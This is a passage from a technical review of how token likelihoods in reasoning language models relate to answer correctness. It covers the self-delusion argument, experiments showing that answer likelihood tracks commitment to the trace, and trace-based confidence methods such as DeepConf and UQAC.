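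The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose comes from causal inference, which distinguishes seeing something happen from making it happen. In an example used by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, a farmer who sees the lawn sprinkler running learns something about the time of year, but a farmer who turns it on does not. Statisticians write *do(r)* for an action of this second kind. Let *θ* stand for the hidden facts and *o* for something the model goes on to predict, such as whether its answer will pass a check. Ordinary prediction after a trace *r* uses

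$$P(o\mid q,r)=\sum_\theta P(o\mid\theta,q,r)\,P(\theta\mid q,r)$$

while a model that treated the trace as its own action would use

$$P(o\mid q,do(r))=\sum_\theta P(o\mid\theta,q,r)\,P(\theta\mid q)$$

Only the last factor differs. In the second formula, writing *r* does not change the model's beliefs about the hidden facts.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest. In three runs of 20 rounds each, a model that treated its earlier choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and in two runs it mostly played an inferior machine. When the model treated its choices as its own actions instead, it explored more and found the best machine in all three runs.

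*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the error could occur in a language model. When asked who wrote a research paper, the model has low confidence in any answer and guesses "Maxwell". Its context now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. In the training data, people who wrote such statements had usually seen the paper, so the model infers that Maxwell probably is the author and repeats the claim with more confidence.

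The error requires a hidden confounder, which is something the model cannot see that influenced both what the writers of the training text wrote and what came next. Ortega and colleagues state that without one, a model's conditioning on its own output causes no delusion, and that the effect is small when the visible text reveals most of what the writers knew. Questions about obscure facts or unclear pictures easily meet this condition. A self-contained mathematics problem may also meet it, even though the question contains everything that determines the answer, because the writers of worked solutions often had an answer key or calculations on scrap paper. A model that cannot do the whole calculation at once may treat its own confident "so the answer is 48" as a sign of such unseen work. This extension to mathematics is plausible, but the experiments with boxes and slot machines do not test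 it.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results eliminates self-delusion in the limit, and they observe a reduction in small games. Modern assistants go through roughly this kind of training, so they may be less prone to self-delusion than a model trained only to predict text. But answer tokens can have a high likelihood without self-delusion, because a model that correctly identifies the sources of its text would still predict that an answer stated three times will be stated a fourth time.

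### When a trace should raise confidence

Conditioning on the trace can still be reasonable. A trace can contain a calculation that the model could not have done in one step, or a check that a wrong answer would have failed, and either is a good reason to be more confident than before. For example, two traces for 17 × 24 can both make their final answers easy to predict, though only the first gives a reason to believe its answer. The first computes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, adds them to get 408, and confirms that 408 ÷ 24 = 17. The second only repeats a guess: "probably 418, so 418, yes, 418".

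Bayes' rule shows how much confidence a trace can justify. The odds that the answer is right should grow by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{trace of this kind}\mid\text{answer right})}{P(\text{trace of this kind}\mid\text{answer wrong})}$$

Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right before we look at its trace, and a successful check appears in 90 percent of traces that end in a right answer and 10 percent of those that end in a wrong one. Seeing a successful check raises the chance to about 0.95, because such checks are 9 times as common in traces that end in a right answer. If the model restates its answer three times equally often whether it is right or wrong, seeing the restatements leaves the chance at 0.7. Raising the chance from 0.7 to 0.99 would require a feature about 42 times as common in traces that end in a right answer as in those that end in a wrong one.

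There is good evidence that reasoning traces often help models reach correct answers. Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's trace. As little as 20 percent of the trace let them solve contest problems they had failed before, and even Qwen3-0.6B improved with partial traces from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different family. Zhou and colleagues forced answers at regular intervals on MATH-500 problems and compared the same unfinished traces over time. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and by 20 points in the 7-billion-parameter version, so some increase in confidence was warranted.

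However, some correct traces end in a guess rather than a derivation. In 20 percent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct traces on AIME 2024, the chance of success stayed flat and jumped only at the end, a pattern that Bachmann and colleagues link almost entirely to lucky guesses. They found no such jumps in Qwen3-32B. The answer-token likelihood is high after both guesses and derivations, so telling them apart requires examining the working or finding a score that depends on it.

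### Two questions a confidence score can answer

The example with 100 questions may suggest that the marginal probability is the right measure and the answer-token likelihood a corrupted version of it. But there are two sensible things to want from a confidence score. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, separate them by when the model gives the score. With *z* = 1 for a correct answer as before, they are

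$$P(z=1\mid q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(z=1\mid q,r,a)$$

Finlay and colleagues train models to output two probabilities, each against its own target. The first is the chance that the model will solve the question, estimated before it has written anything. The second is the chance that a particular answer is right, given the trace that led to it.

The marginal probability of an answer across traces can differ greatly from the probability that the answer is correct, without either being wrong. Suppose a model is asked for a factor of 8,051, and one trace in ten finds 83 and confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Before reasoning, the right confidence is 0.1. After the multiplication succeeds, it is close to 1, and that nine other traces would have failed is no reason to doubt the result. The marginal probability of "83" is still about 0.1, so it would badly understate how trustworthy this answer is.

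The two targets constrain each other, because the second must average out to the first:

$$P(z=1\mid q)=\mathbb{E}\left[P(z=1\mid q,r,a)\right]$$

In the factoring case, the average confidence can be 0.1 only if the confidence in the other nine answers is near 0. A model that gives 0.99 after every trace, on questions it solves 70 percent of the time, breaks this rule because its average confidence should be 0.7. The answer-token likelihood is easy to mistake for the second target because both depend on the same information, but it measures only how likely the model is to write *a*.

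One can also measure how much more predictable a trace makes an answer, with no reference to correctness. The surprisal of an answer is its log-probability with the sign reversed. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, define an anchoring score as the fraction of the answer's surprisal that the trace removes. With *ℓ* for the average log-probability per answer token, it is

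$$\frac{\ell(a\mid q,r)-\ell(a\mid q)}{-\ell(a\mid q)}$$

and they set negative values to zero. If the answer's tokens average 3 bits of surprisal without the trace, a typical probability of 0.125, and 0.0145 bits with it, a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.995. It is 0.995 whether the answer is right or wrong, since no term in the formula refers to the truth.

Peng and colleagues designed the score for traces that a model writes as training data while it can see the answer. They expect valid reasoning to make its answer more predictable too, so a high score does not by itself show that a trace is a rationalisation. In one control condition, they took ordinary traces, written without seeing the answer, and appended neutral filler and an unordered list of terms from the answer. The list raised the score even though it contained no reasoning.

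## The view that the final answer's likelihood measures commitment

Some researchers hold that once a model has written a trace, a high likelihood for the final answer means only that the model settled on that answer in its trace. Welch and colleagues write that the token probabilities come to reflect the model's commitment to its own trace, and that they don't distinguish this commitment from well-founded confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) reached the same view about text-only models in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They call the answer token an extraction step, in which the model copies the label that the trace supports, so the token's probability depends on how clearly the trace supports a label, not on whether the label is right.

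The strict version of this view implies that the final answer's likelihood after a trace is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A more modest version is that it is less useful than the likelihood of an answer given without a trace. The evidence for the modest version is strong, but the strict version seems true of some models on some tasks and false of others.

### Ranking with and without reasoning

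Welch and colleagues studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They prompted Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B to answer the same questions both directly and after thinking step by step. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons without being prompted.

The questions came from four datasets. OK-VQA questions are about photographs but require outside knowledge, such as how many chromosomes the animals in the picture have. MathVista questions require several steps of mathematical reasoning about figures, and MMMU-Pro-Vision contains expert-level questions presented as images. The task in the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset is to identify the breed of a cat or dog. Welch and colleagues included it as a control, because reasoning should hardly help with this task.

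The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. PRR measures how well the answer-token likelihood ranks answers. This likelihood is the plain product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

| Dataset | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, prompted reasoning | Accuracy, Thinking version | PRR, direct answer | PRR, prompted reasoning | PRR, Thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
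| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.2% | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% | 52.1% | 56.0% | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% | 46.0% | 56.6% | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| MathVista | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |

On MathVista, prompted reasoning raised accuracy from 63.6 to 70.4 percent but lowered the PRR from 0.432 to 0.219. The Thinking version was right 80.3 percent of the time, but its PRR was 0.011, barely better than rejecting answers at random. Mean token entropy did slightly worse than random for the same version, with a PRR of −0.056. On the pet photographs, accuracy hardly changed but PRR fell from 0.710 to 0.231, so the ranking can get much worse even when reasoning has little effect on accuracy.

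The other three models followed the same pattern. PRR fell in all 16 combinations of model and dataset when the models reasoned before answering. The smallest drop was 0.08, for Gemma3-4B on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where the model was right only 19 percent of the time and the PRR of its direct answers was 0.118. The largest drop was 0.63, from 0.644 to 0.010, for Qwen3-VL-32B on the pets dataset. By contrast, the PRR of agreement between sampled answers rose with reasoning on every dataset except pets.

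The results on MMMU-Pro-Vision fit this view less well. The Thinking version kept most of the direct answers' PRR, and its Monte Carlo sequence entropy ranked answers better than it did for direct answers, with a PRR of 0.556 against 0.447. This may be because traces on very hard questions often fail to settle the answer, as Singal suggested for HallusionBench.

### From higher likelihoods to a worse ranking

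Welch and colleagues attribute the loss to implicit answer conditioning. If *s* is the confidence score, the trace changes it by

$$\Delta s=s(a\mid q,r)-s(a\mid q)$$

In their account, the signature of the effect is that this change is positive and, on average, about as large for wrong answers as for right ones:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta s\mid a\text{ right}]\approx\mathbb{E}[\Delta s\mid a\text{ wrong}]$$

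To check this, they sorted the MathVista questions into four groups by whether the model was right without reasoning and whether it was right with it. The likelihood tended to rise in all four, including the group that was wrong both times. They also tracked the final answer's likelihood along Qwen3-VL-8B's traces, and the average curves for right and wrong answers rose almost together.

These results don't yet explain the worse ranking, because an equal rise in every answer's log-odds would leave the order unchanged. The ranking gets worse only if the rise varies between traces for reasons largely unrelated to correctness, or if the scores are so close to 1 that trivial differences decide the order. Differences in how many times traces mention their answers could plausibly cause such variation in the rise.

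Welch and colleagues therefore counted how often each trace mentioned the final answer. They illustrate the result with Qwen3-VL-32B on OK-VQA, where the answers are a word or two long and easy to find in a trace. The more often the trace contained the answer, the higher the answer's likelihood, even among wrong answers alone. The correlation was positive across all four datasets and all the prompted models. Agreement and the model's stated confidence had almost no correlation with the number of mentions.

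Such a correlation could also arise if a model's strong initial inclination towards an answer led it both to mention that answer more often and to give it a higher likelihood at the end. Looking only at wrong answers rules out correctness as the common cause, but not this initial inclination.

Trace length is a rival explanation, since more text might itself make a model more certain. Welch and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the number of reasoning tokens and each confidence score, holding correctness constant. It was negative for every score, so longer traces went with lower confidence. This is some evidence against length as the cause, but not proof. Models tend to write more on harder questions, so we can't infer from the correlation how lengthening a trace on the same question would change the likelihood.

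The sampling settings are also an unlikely cause. For the Qwen models, Welch and colleagues used a presence penalty of 1.5 or 2, which discourages repetition by subtracting that amount from the logit of any token the model has already written. The link with mentions appeared despite this penalty.

In a more extreme test, Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason about and answer 200 randomly chosen MathVista questions. They then asked it to reason further and answer again for several rounds, keeping all the earlier traces and answers in the context. The summed log-probability of the answer tokens was clearly below zero in the first round. From the second round on it was close to zero, which means a probability close to 1. They comment that the model was becoming more committed to repeating itself, not more accurate.

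This test resembles the experiments with repeated sentences more than an ordinary trace, because the context contained earlier answers in exactly the same format as the next one. Induction heads could predict the new answer from those alone. The test therefore shows how far the likelihood can rise once an answer has been given, but it is weak evidence of how much of the rise in a single trace comes from copying.

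### Masking the answer

A better test is to change the trace and see whether the ranking changes. Welch and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-8B as follows:

1. They took finished traces in which the model's predicted answer appeared word for word. On OK-VQA there were 3,900 of these.
2. They replaced every exact occurrence of that answer in the trace with a mask marker and left the final answer as it was.
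3. They fed the question, the picture and the masked trace back to the model and computed the likelihood of the same answer again. The model generated nothing new, so accuracy could not change.
4. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the original trace and computed the likelihood once more.

| PRR | Direct answer | Full trace | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
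|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, answer-token likelihood | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| OK-VQA, mean token entropy | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |
| MathVista, answer-token likelihood | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |
| MathVista, mean token entropy | 0.526 | 0.075 | 0.264 | 0.010 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer raised the PRR of the likelihood from 0.141 to 0.475, nearly back to the 0.498 of direct answers. Random masking raised it only to 0.210. For token entropy, masking the answer recovered about three fifths of the loss.

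On MathVista, masking the answer raised the PRR only from 0.115 to 0.200, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Random masking made the ranking worse there, and Welch and colleagues suggest that it removed tokens the calculation needed. Masking the answer may have removed needed tokens too, because a number such as 12 can be both the final answer and part of the working. Compared with random masking instead of the full trace, masking the answer raised the PRR by 0.23 on MathVista and 0.27 on OK-VQA, so the two datasets may differ less than they appear to.

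Every condition with a trace used the same question, picture and answer, so the masking must have caused the differences in their results. The experiment therefore shows that mentions of the answer cause much of the loss in ranking on OK-VQA, which the correlations could not show.

Masking removes the answer's words from the trace but leaves the conclusion. A trace about a vase might still mention a glossy glaze and fired clay just before the gap where "ceramic" stood, and attention heads that copy meaning could recover the answer from those words. Any effect the trace still has after masking could come from this leftover commitment or from real evidence for the answer, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

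The control is also imperfect because randomly chosen tokens are often punctuation or words like "the", while an answer is usually a noun or a number. Masking other nouns, or mentions of a rival answer, would be a closer match. Masking only the final answer also leaves any rival answers visible. If the model weighs "ceramic" against "glass" in a trace and chooses "ceramic", only "glass" remains after masking, which probably lowers the likelihood of "ceramic". The model may well weigh alternatives more often on questions it gets wrong, so part of the improved ranking could come from leaving those alternatives visible rather than from preventing copying.

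Alternatively, the PRR may have recovered on OK-VQA because, with the key word masked, the model relied largely on the question and the picture, and so on the judgement it would have made without reasoning. That would explain why the PRR returned almost to the level of direct answers but not above it. It would also explain the weaker recovery on MathVista, where many answers depend on a calculation that the model can't do without intermediate steps. If so, masking mostly discards the trace, including any good reasons in it, and doesn't uncover a good measure of confidence in the reasoned answer.

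### Swapping the trace

Yaldiz and colleagues went further and replaced the whole trace. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where the model labels a message "Safe" or "Unsafe". They wanted to know why reinforcement learning leaves such models overconfident, but they ran both diagnostic tests on the models before that training.

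They first sampled 64 traces per question and recorded the probability of the answer token at the end of each, looking for traces after which the model was less than certain.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA: answers with a probability above 0.99 | 97.6% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Moderation: answers with a probability above 0.99 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| CommonsenseQA: answer changed after the swap | 92.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
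| Moderation: answer changed after the swap | 100.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

In these models, hardly any traces left the answer unsettled. The smallest model was right on only 67 percent of CommonsenseQA's test questions, so its likelihoods were far from calibrated.

For the swap, Yaldiz and colleagues took cases in which the model had assigned its label a probability close to 1. They replaced the trace with one that the model had written for a different item in the same dataset and that led to a different label. For example, a CommonsenseQA question that the model had answered with B might get a trace from an unrelated question whose answer was D, and a message that the model had labeled safe might get the trace for an unsafe one. The style and the answer options stayed the same.

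The model switched to the borrowed trace's label in 92 to 100 percent of cases (lower half of the table). The new answers again had probabilities very close to 1. The borrowed trace contained no evidence about the question, so the likelihood was high without any support for the answer. This clearly shows that the likelihood can measure commitment alone.

This is weaker evidence about ordinary traces, which at least address the right question. The CommonsenseQA prompt instructed the model to output only its final decision after the reasoning, and copying the label from the trace is a reasonable way to follow that instruction. Yaldiz and colleagues also assume that a conflicting trace makes the model more uncertain internally, but they don't measure that uncertainty separately. An on-topic trace with one bad step would be a more realistic test. The planted errors of Zhou and colleagues come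 closer to this, and there the model followed the trace less often, especially when it could continue reasoning.

### How early the model commits

If the likelihood at the end reflects a commitment, one can ask when the model made it. To find out, in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after each sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the probability of the answer's most likely first token. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions, and kept only traces that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5.

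Confidence mostly jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the jump, the model's answer did not change, although the later text often included doubts and rechecks. Depending on the dataset, the jump came after 13 to 23 percent of the trace's tokens in Gemma and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b.

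Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the jump, the model still gave its original answer in 95 percent of runs. When they cut the trace at the jump and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the model did so in 61 percent. The first condition had some advantage, because the passage that had settled the answer was still intact. But the results suggest that the answer depends mainly on the reasoning before the jump, and its likelihood probably does too.

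Some researchers who need a usable likelihood from a reasoning model no longer take it from the answer field. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) stopped the traces of Gemini 3 Flash and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 95 percent of the way through and asked for the current answer, because probabilities after the full trace can be heavily saturated. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) cut Gemini 3 Flash's traces at 90 percent, where accuracy was not significantly different from accuracy after the whole trace.

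Cutting the trace at 90 percent removes the last and most explicit statements of the answer, so it should spread the probabilities out. But if Gemini settles on its answers as early as the models that Scalena and colleagues tested, most of the commitment has already happened by then. The probabilities would then be less extreme but would still measure commitment.

### A preregistered comparison that ran into the problem

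Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) unexpectedly ran into the same problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They had preregistered a comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence, meaning the probabilities that a model writes out on request. Their prompts asked for brief reasoning, then an answer, then the chance that it was correct or, for most multiple-choice questions, a probability for every option. After collecting the data, they realized that if the reasoning already contains a phrase like "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability of the answer token that follows is heavily biased. They therefore based their main results on stated confidence and put the token analysis in an appendix, to be transparent about the original plan.

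The appendix covers GPT-4o and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's o3 did not provide usable token probabilities. Michael and colleagues rescaled the option probabilities to add up to one. GPT-4o's interface returned only the five most likely tokens, so they assigned a probability of zero to any missing option.

The two measures had similar calibration errors, though stated confidence had the lower ECE in most cases. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. The models often stated their confidence in multiples of 5 percent, but fewer than 1 percent of the token probabilities were such multiples.

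Stated confidence can also be far too high. On logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36 percent of the time but stated an average confidence of 86 percent. The narrow gap between the two measures is to be expected, since both were conditional on the same reasoning trace and the model stated its probabilities after giving the answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o was 97 percent accurate, so even a likelihood of 1 for every answer would have been only 3 points too high. Easy tests therefore can't reveal much overconfidence.

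*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of token probabilities with stated confidence reached conflicting conclusions, and finds that which measure performs better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are identical. A small advantage in ECE for three models is therefore weak evidence for preferring stated confidence. Michael and colleagues support the case for commitment mainly by explaining why they distrust their own planned measure.

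### Text-only models and the exceptions

Two studies of text-only models suggest that the effect extends beyond vision-language models, where a trace's confident description of a picture may hide the fact that the picture is blurred or ambiguous. The studies also help to explain exceptions to the effect.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, with and without asking them to reason first. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open-weight models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. All seven gave their chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the option was wrong. Part of that difference may be because wrong answers started with lower probabilities and had more room to rise.

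Reasoning increased ECE in the five open-weight models, most in the two Llama models, where it went from 0.11 to 0.28 and 0.29. ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11 in GPT-4o and from 0.21 to 0.18 in GPT-4o-mini. Fu and colleagues then looked only at questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is the same in both conditions, so only the probabilities can change the ECE. It rose in all seven models, including GPT-4o, where it went from 0.07 to 0.09. The lower ECE in the two OpenAI models on the full test therefore seems to come from better answers rather than better probabilities.

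Most of the exceptions in the study by Welch and colleagues look similar. The ECE of the answer-token likelihood got worse with reasoning in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with the sharpest contrast in InternVL3-9B on MathVista, where it went from 0.047 to 0.200. It improved in the other three:

- For Qwen3-VL-32B on the pets, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.136 as accuracy rose from 82.2 to 86.4 percent. A model that is right 86.4 percent of the time and gives every answer a likelihood of 1 has an ECE of exactly 0.136. With a PRR of 0.010, this is probably very nearly what happened.
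- For Qwen3-VL-32B on MMMU-Pro-Vision, ECE fell by only 0.02, from 0.431 to 0.410, although accuracy rose by 14 points. Average confidence must have risen by almost as much as accuracy did, if the model was overconfident throughout.
- For Gemma3-4B on the pets, ECE fell from 0.301 to 0.161, which is far more than a 5-point gain in accuracy can explain. Here the likelihoods themselves probably came down, from an average of about 0.95 to about 0.87. This is the one case that really goes against the claim that reasoning inflates them.

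In all three, the ranking still got worse. Even for Gemma3-4B on the pets, PRR fell from 0.498 to 0.200.

The strict version of the view holds up less well in text-only models. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on three multiple-choice datasets. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose and the entropy over the options fell by 49 to 93 percent. The AUROC of the token probabilities also fell, but stayed well above chance. For the DeepSeek model, it went from 72 to 64 percent on MMLU and from 78 to 70 percent on ARC-Challenge's science questions. For Llama, it stayed at 74 percent or above on all three datasets.

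Even when nearly every likelihood is high, the small differences between them can still contain some information about whether an answer is correct. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a model gave its wrong option a probability of 94 percent after a coherent but mistaken argument about a moral question, whereas options that followed correct reasoning typically got more than 99 percent. This is a single case, but gaps like it would keep AUROC above 0.5.

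All these experiments used short answers. In the study by Welch and colleagues, answers averaged between one and four tokens, and the prompted traces were often short too, at about 40 to 50 tokens on OK-VQA. Yaldiz and colleagues examined only single-token decisions, in one family of models with at most 8 billion parameters. A short answer is easy to state in full before the answer field, and copying should be strongest when that happens. When the final answer is a proof or a program, the trace may settle the approach but leave much of the wording open. The likelihood would then reflect both commitment to the approach and uncertainty about the wording.

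## The view that likelihoods along the trace indicate correctness

The answer tokens may all have probabilities near 1, but probabilities in the trace vary much more. Models tend to give high probabilities to routine arithmetic and lower ones to words that change the course of the reasoning, such as "wait" or "alternatively". Some researchers therefore measure confidence from the trace instead of the answer, arguing that low probabilities there indicate unreliable reasoning.

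This view has some support, since traces that end in wrong answers often have lower likelihoods. It is much less clear that the likelihoods add any information beyond signals that are easier to compute, especially the length of the trace.

### How DeepConf scores a trace

Majority voting picks the most common answer from a model's many attempts at the same question, giving each trace one vote regardless of how sound its reasoning is. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed DeepConf, which removes the least confident traces before the vote or stops them before they finish.

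DeepConf starts from the *k* most likely tokens at each position *i* of the trace. Token confidence is their average log-probability with the sign reversed:

$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

Token confidence measures how peaked the distribution is, not how likely the chosen token was. When *k* is 3, for example, top candidates with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005 give a token confidence of 3.31, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.24. The higher figure comes almost entirely from the two unlikely candidates.

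DeepConf then turns these values into a vote:

1. It averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens.
2. It takes the lowest of these averages as the score of the trace.
3. It keeps the traces with the highest scores, either the top 10 percent or the top 90 percent.
4. Each remaining trace votes for its answer with a weight equal to its score, and the answer with the largest total wins.

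Fu and colleagues prefer the lowest window because an average over the whole trace can hide a short breakdown among thousands of fluent tokens. They also tested the average of the lowest tenth of the windows and a score they call tail confidence, which covers only the last 2,048 tokens.

Scoring a trace by its lowest window also saves computation, because the program can stop a trace once a window falls below some threshold. Nothing the model writes later can raise the score. For each question, the program lets the model write 16 complete traces and sets the threshold at the lowest score among those it would keep. It then stops any new trace whose window average drops below that. If it keeps only the top 10 percent, the threshold is close to the best of the 16 scores, and most new traces end early. Sampling stops when one answer holds 95 percent of the weighted vote, or when the number of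 traces reaches 512.

### Accuracy and token savings

Fu and colleagues tested open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on four mathematics contests and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows accuracy on two of the contests, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The accuracies in the last two columns are based on 512 complete traces per question. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3-8B model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

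| Model and contest | One trace | Majority vote | Vote among the top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The 99.9 percent is the best-known of these results, but AIME has 30 problems, so the gain over majority voting is less than one problem. DeepSeek-8B's gain of 14 points on HMMT is about four problems. Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing on either contest, and GPT-OSS-120B lost 4 points on HMMT. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to questions on which the model is confident and wrong. Keeping 90 percent of the traces is safer but usually makes little difference.

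The benefit comes from discarding traces, not from weighting them. When every trace voted, weighting the votes by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with plain voting. The confidences of traces for the same question are probably too similar for weighting to overturn a majority.

The savings come from the version that stops traces early. With the top-10-percent setting, three models on four contests used 44 to 85 percent fewer tokens than 512 complete traces would take. The largest saving, 84.7 percent, was for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, where accuracy was 97.9 percent, compared with 97.1 percent for the full vote. The 99.9 percent accuracy came from a different version of the method. Some of the saving does not depend on token likelihoods, because the rule that ends sampling at 95 percent agreement would also save tokens under plain voting.

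### Self-certainty, PiCSAR and UQAC

Self-certainty is an older relative of DeepConf's token confidence. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between a uniform distribution over the *V* tokens of the vocabulary and the model's own prediction:

$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,P_i(j)\bigr)$$

If *k* in DeepConf's formula were the vocabulary size *V*, token confidence would equal self-certainty plus the constant log *V*, so averaging either measure over each trace would rank the traces identically.

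Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, used self-certainty to choose each step of a trace as the model wrote it. The model sampled two, four or eight candidates for the next step and kept the one with the highest average self-certainty. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters did better this way than with a single ordinary trace, and in several cases matched or beat majority voting with a similar amount of computation. In ordinary traces, self-certainty was higher from the earliest steps when the final answer was right. Applying the selection only to the first few steps produced most of the gain, which suggests that the choice of approach matters more than later hesitation. Wrong traces were also more often long.

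PiCSAR, a method from 2025 for choosing among sampled traces, combines the likelihood of the trace with that of the answer:

$$\log P(r,a\mid q)=\log P(r\mid q)+\log P(a\mid q,r)$$

When the answer tokens have probabilities close to 1, the last term is close to zero and the ranking depends almost entirely on the trace. Every token in the trace adds a negative number to the sum, so short traces tend to score higher unless one divides the sum by the number of tokens.

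*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) presents UQAC, a method meant to use only the tokens that matter to the answer. It starts at the answer tokens and finds up to three earlier tokens that the model attended to most. It repeats the search from those tokens until it reaches the question. It then keeps at most ten of the selected tokens, those whose internal representations are most similar to the answer's. The score is the product of the probabilities of these tokens and the answer tokens.

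UQAC is meant to approximate the marginal answer probability, and one version sums over several alternatives. But that version changes only one selected token at a time, which gives about seven variants on average. These all stay close to a single trace, so if that trace rests on a wrong approach, most of them will share it.

The next table gives averages over nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and BBH mixes logical, mathematical and commonsense tasks.

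| | AUROC: GSM8K | MATH | BBH | ECE: GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token likelihood | 0.607 | 0.739 | 0.661 | 48.4% | 43.7% | 38.1% |
| Joint likelihood of trace and answer | 0.667 | 0.790 | 0.636 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 45.3% |
| UQAC with the filter | 0.607 | 0.680 | 0.651 | 28.0% | 21.6% | 22.1% |

UQAC greatly lowers ECE, but it ranks answers no better than the answer-token likelihood does, and worse on MATH. The joint likelihood ranks best on the two mathematics sets but has the worst ECE, because the product over hundreds of tokens is usually close to zero. Li, Qiang and colleagues attribute its good ranking to length, since wrong responses were longer on these sets and each extra token lowers the product. The advantage disappeared on BBH, where worked examples in the prompt kept the responses to similar lengths.

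### Entropy in the trace and in the answer

Singal compared the entropy of trace tokens with that of answer tokens on POPE's yes-or-no questions. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct writes no trace, and its answer entropy separated false from true "yes" answers with an AUROC of 0.899. In the Thinking version of the model, answer entropy was at chance (0.492). Mean trace entropy did better, at 0.647, but remained below the Instruct model's answer entropy. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, trace entropy reached 0.759 and answer entropy 0.716. InternVL3-8B wrote a trace for only half the questions, and on those the two measures were nearly equal, at 0.608 and 0.602.

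These figures depend on only 34 false "yes" answers for Qwen, 35 for GLM and 17 for InternVL3. With about 35 errors, the standard error of an AUROC is roughly 0.05, so the advantage for GLM may well be due to chance. A larger sample supports the Qwen result. On HallusionBench, where the model gave 129 false "yes" answers, trace entropy reached an AUROC of 0.764 and answer entropy 0.662. In a pilot with 97 free-form questions about pictures, the figures were 0.733 and 0.467.

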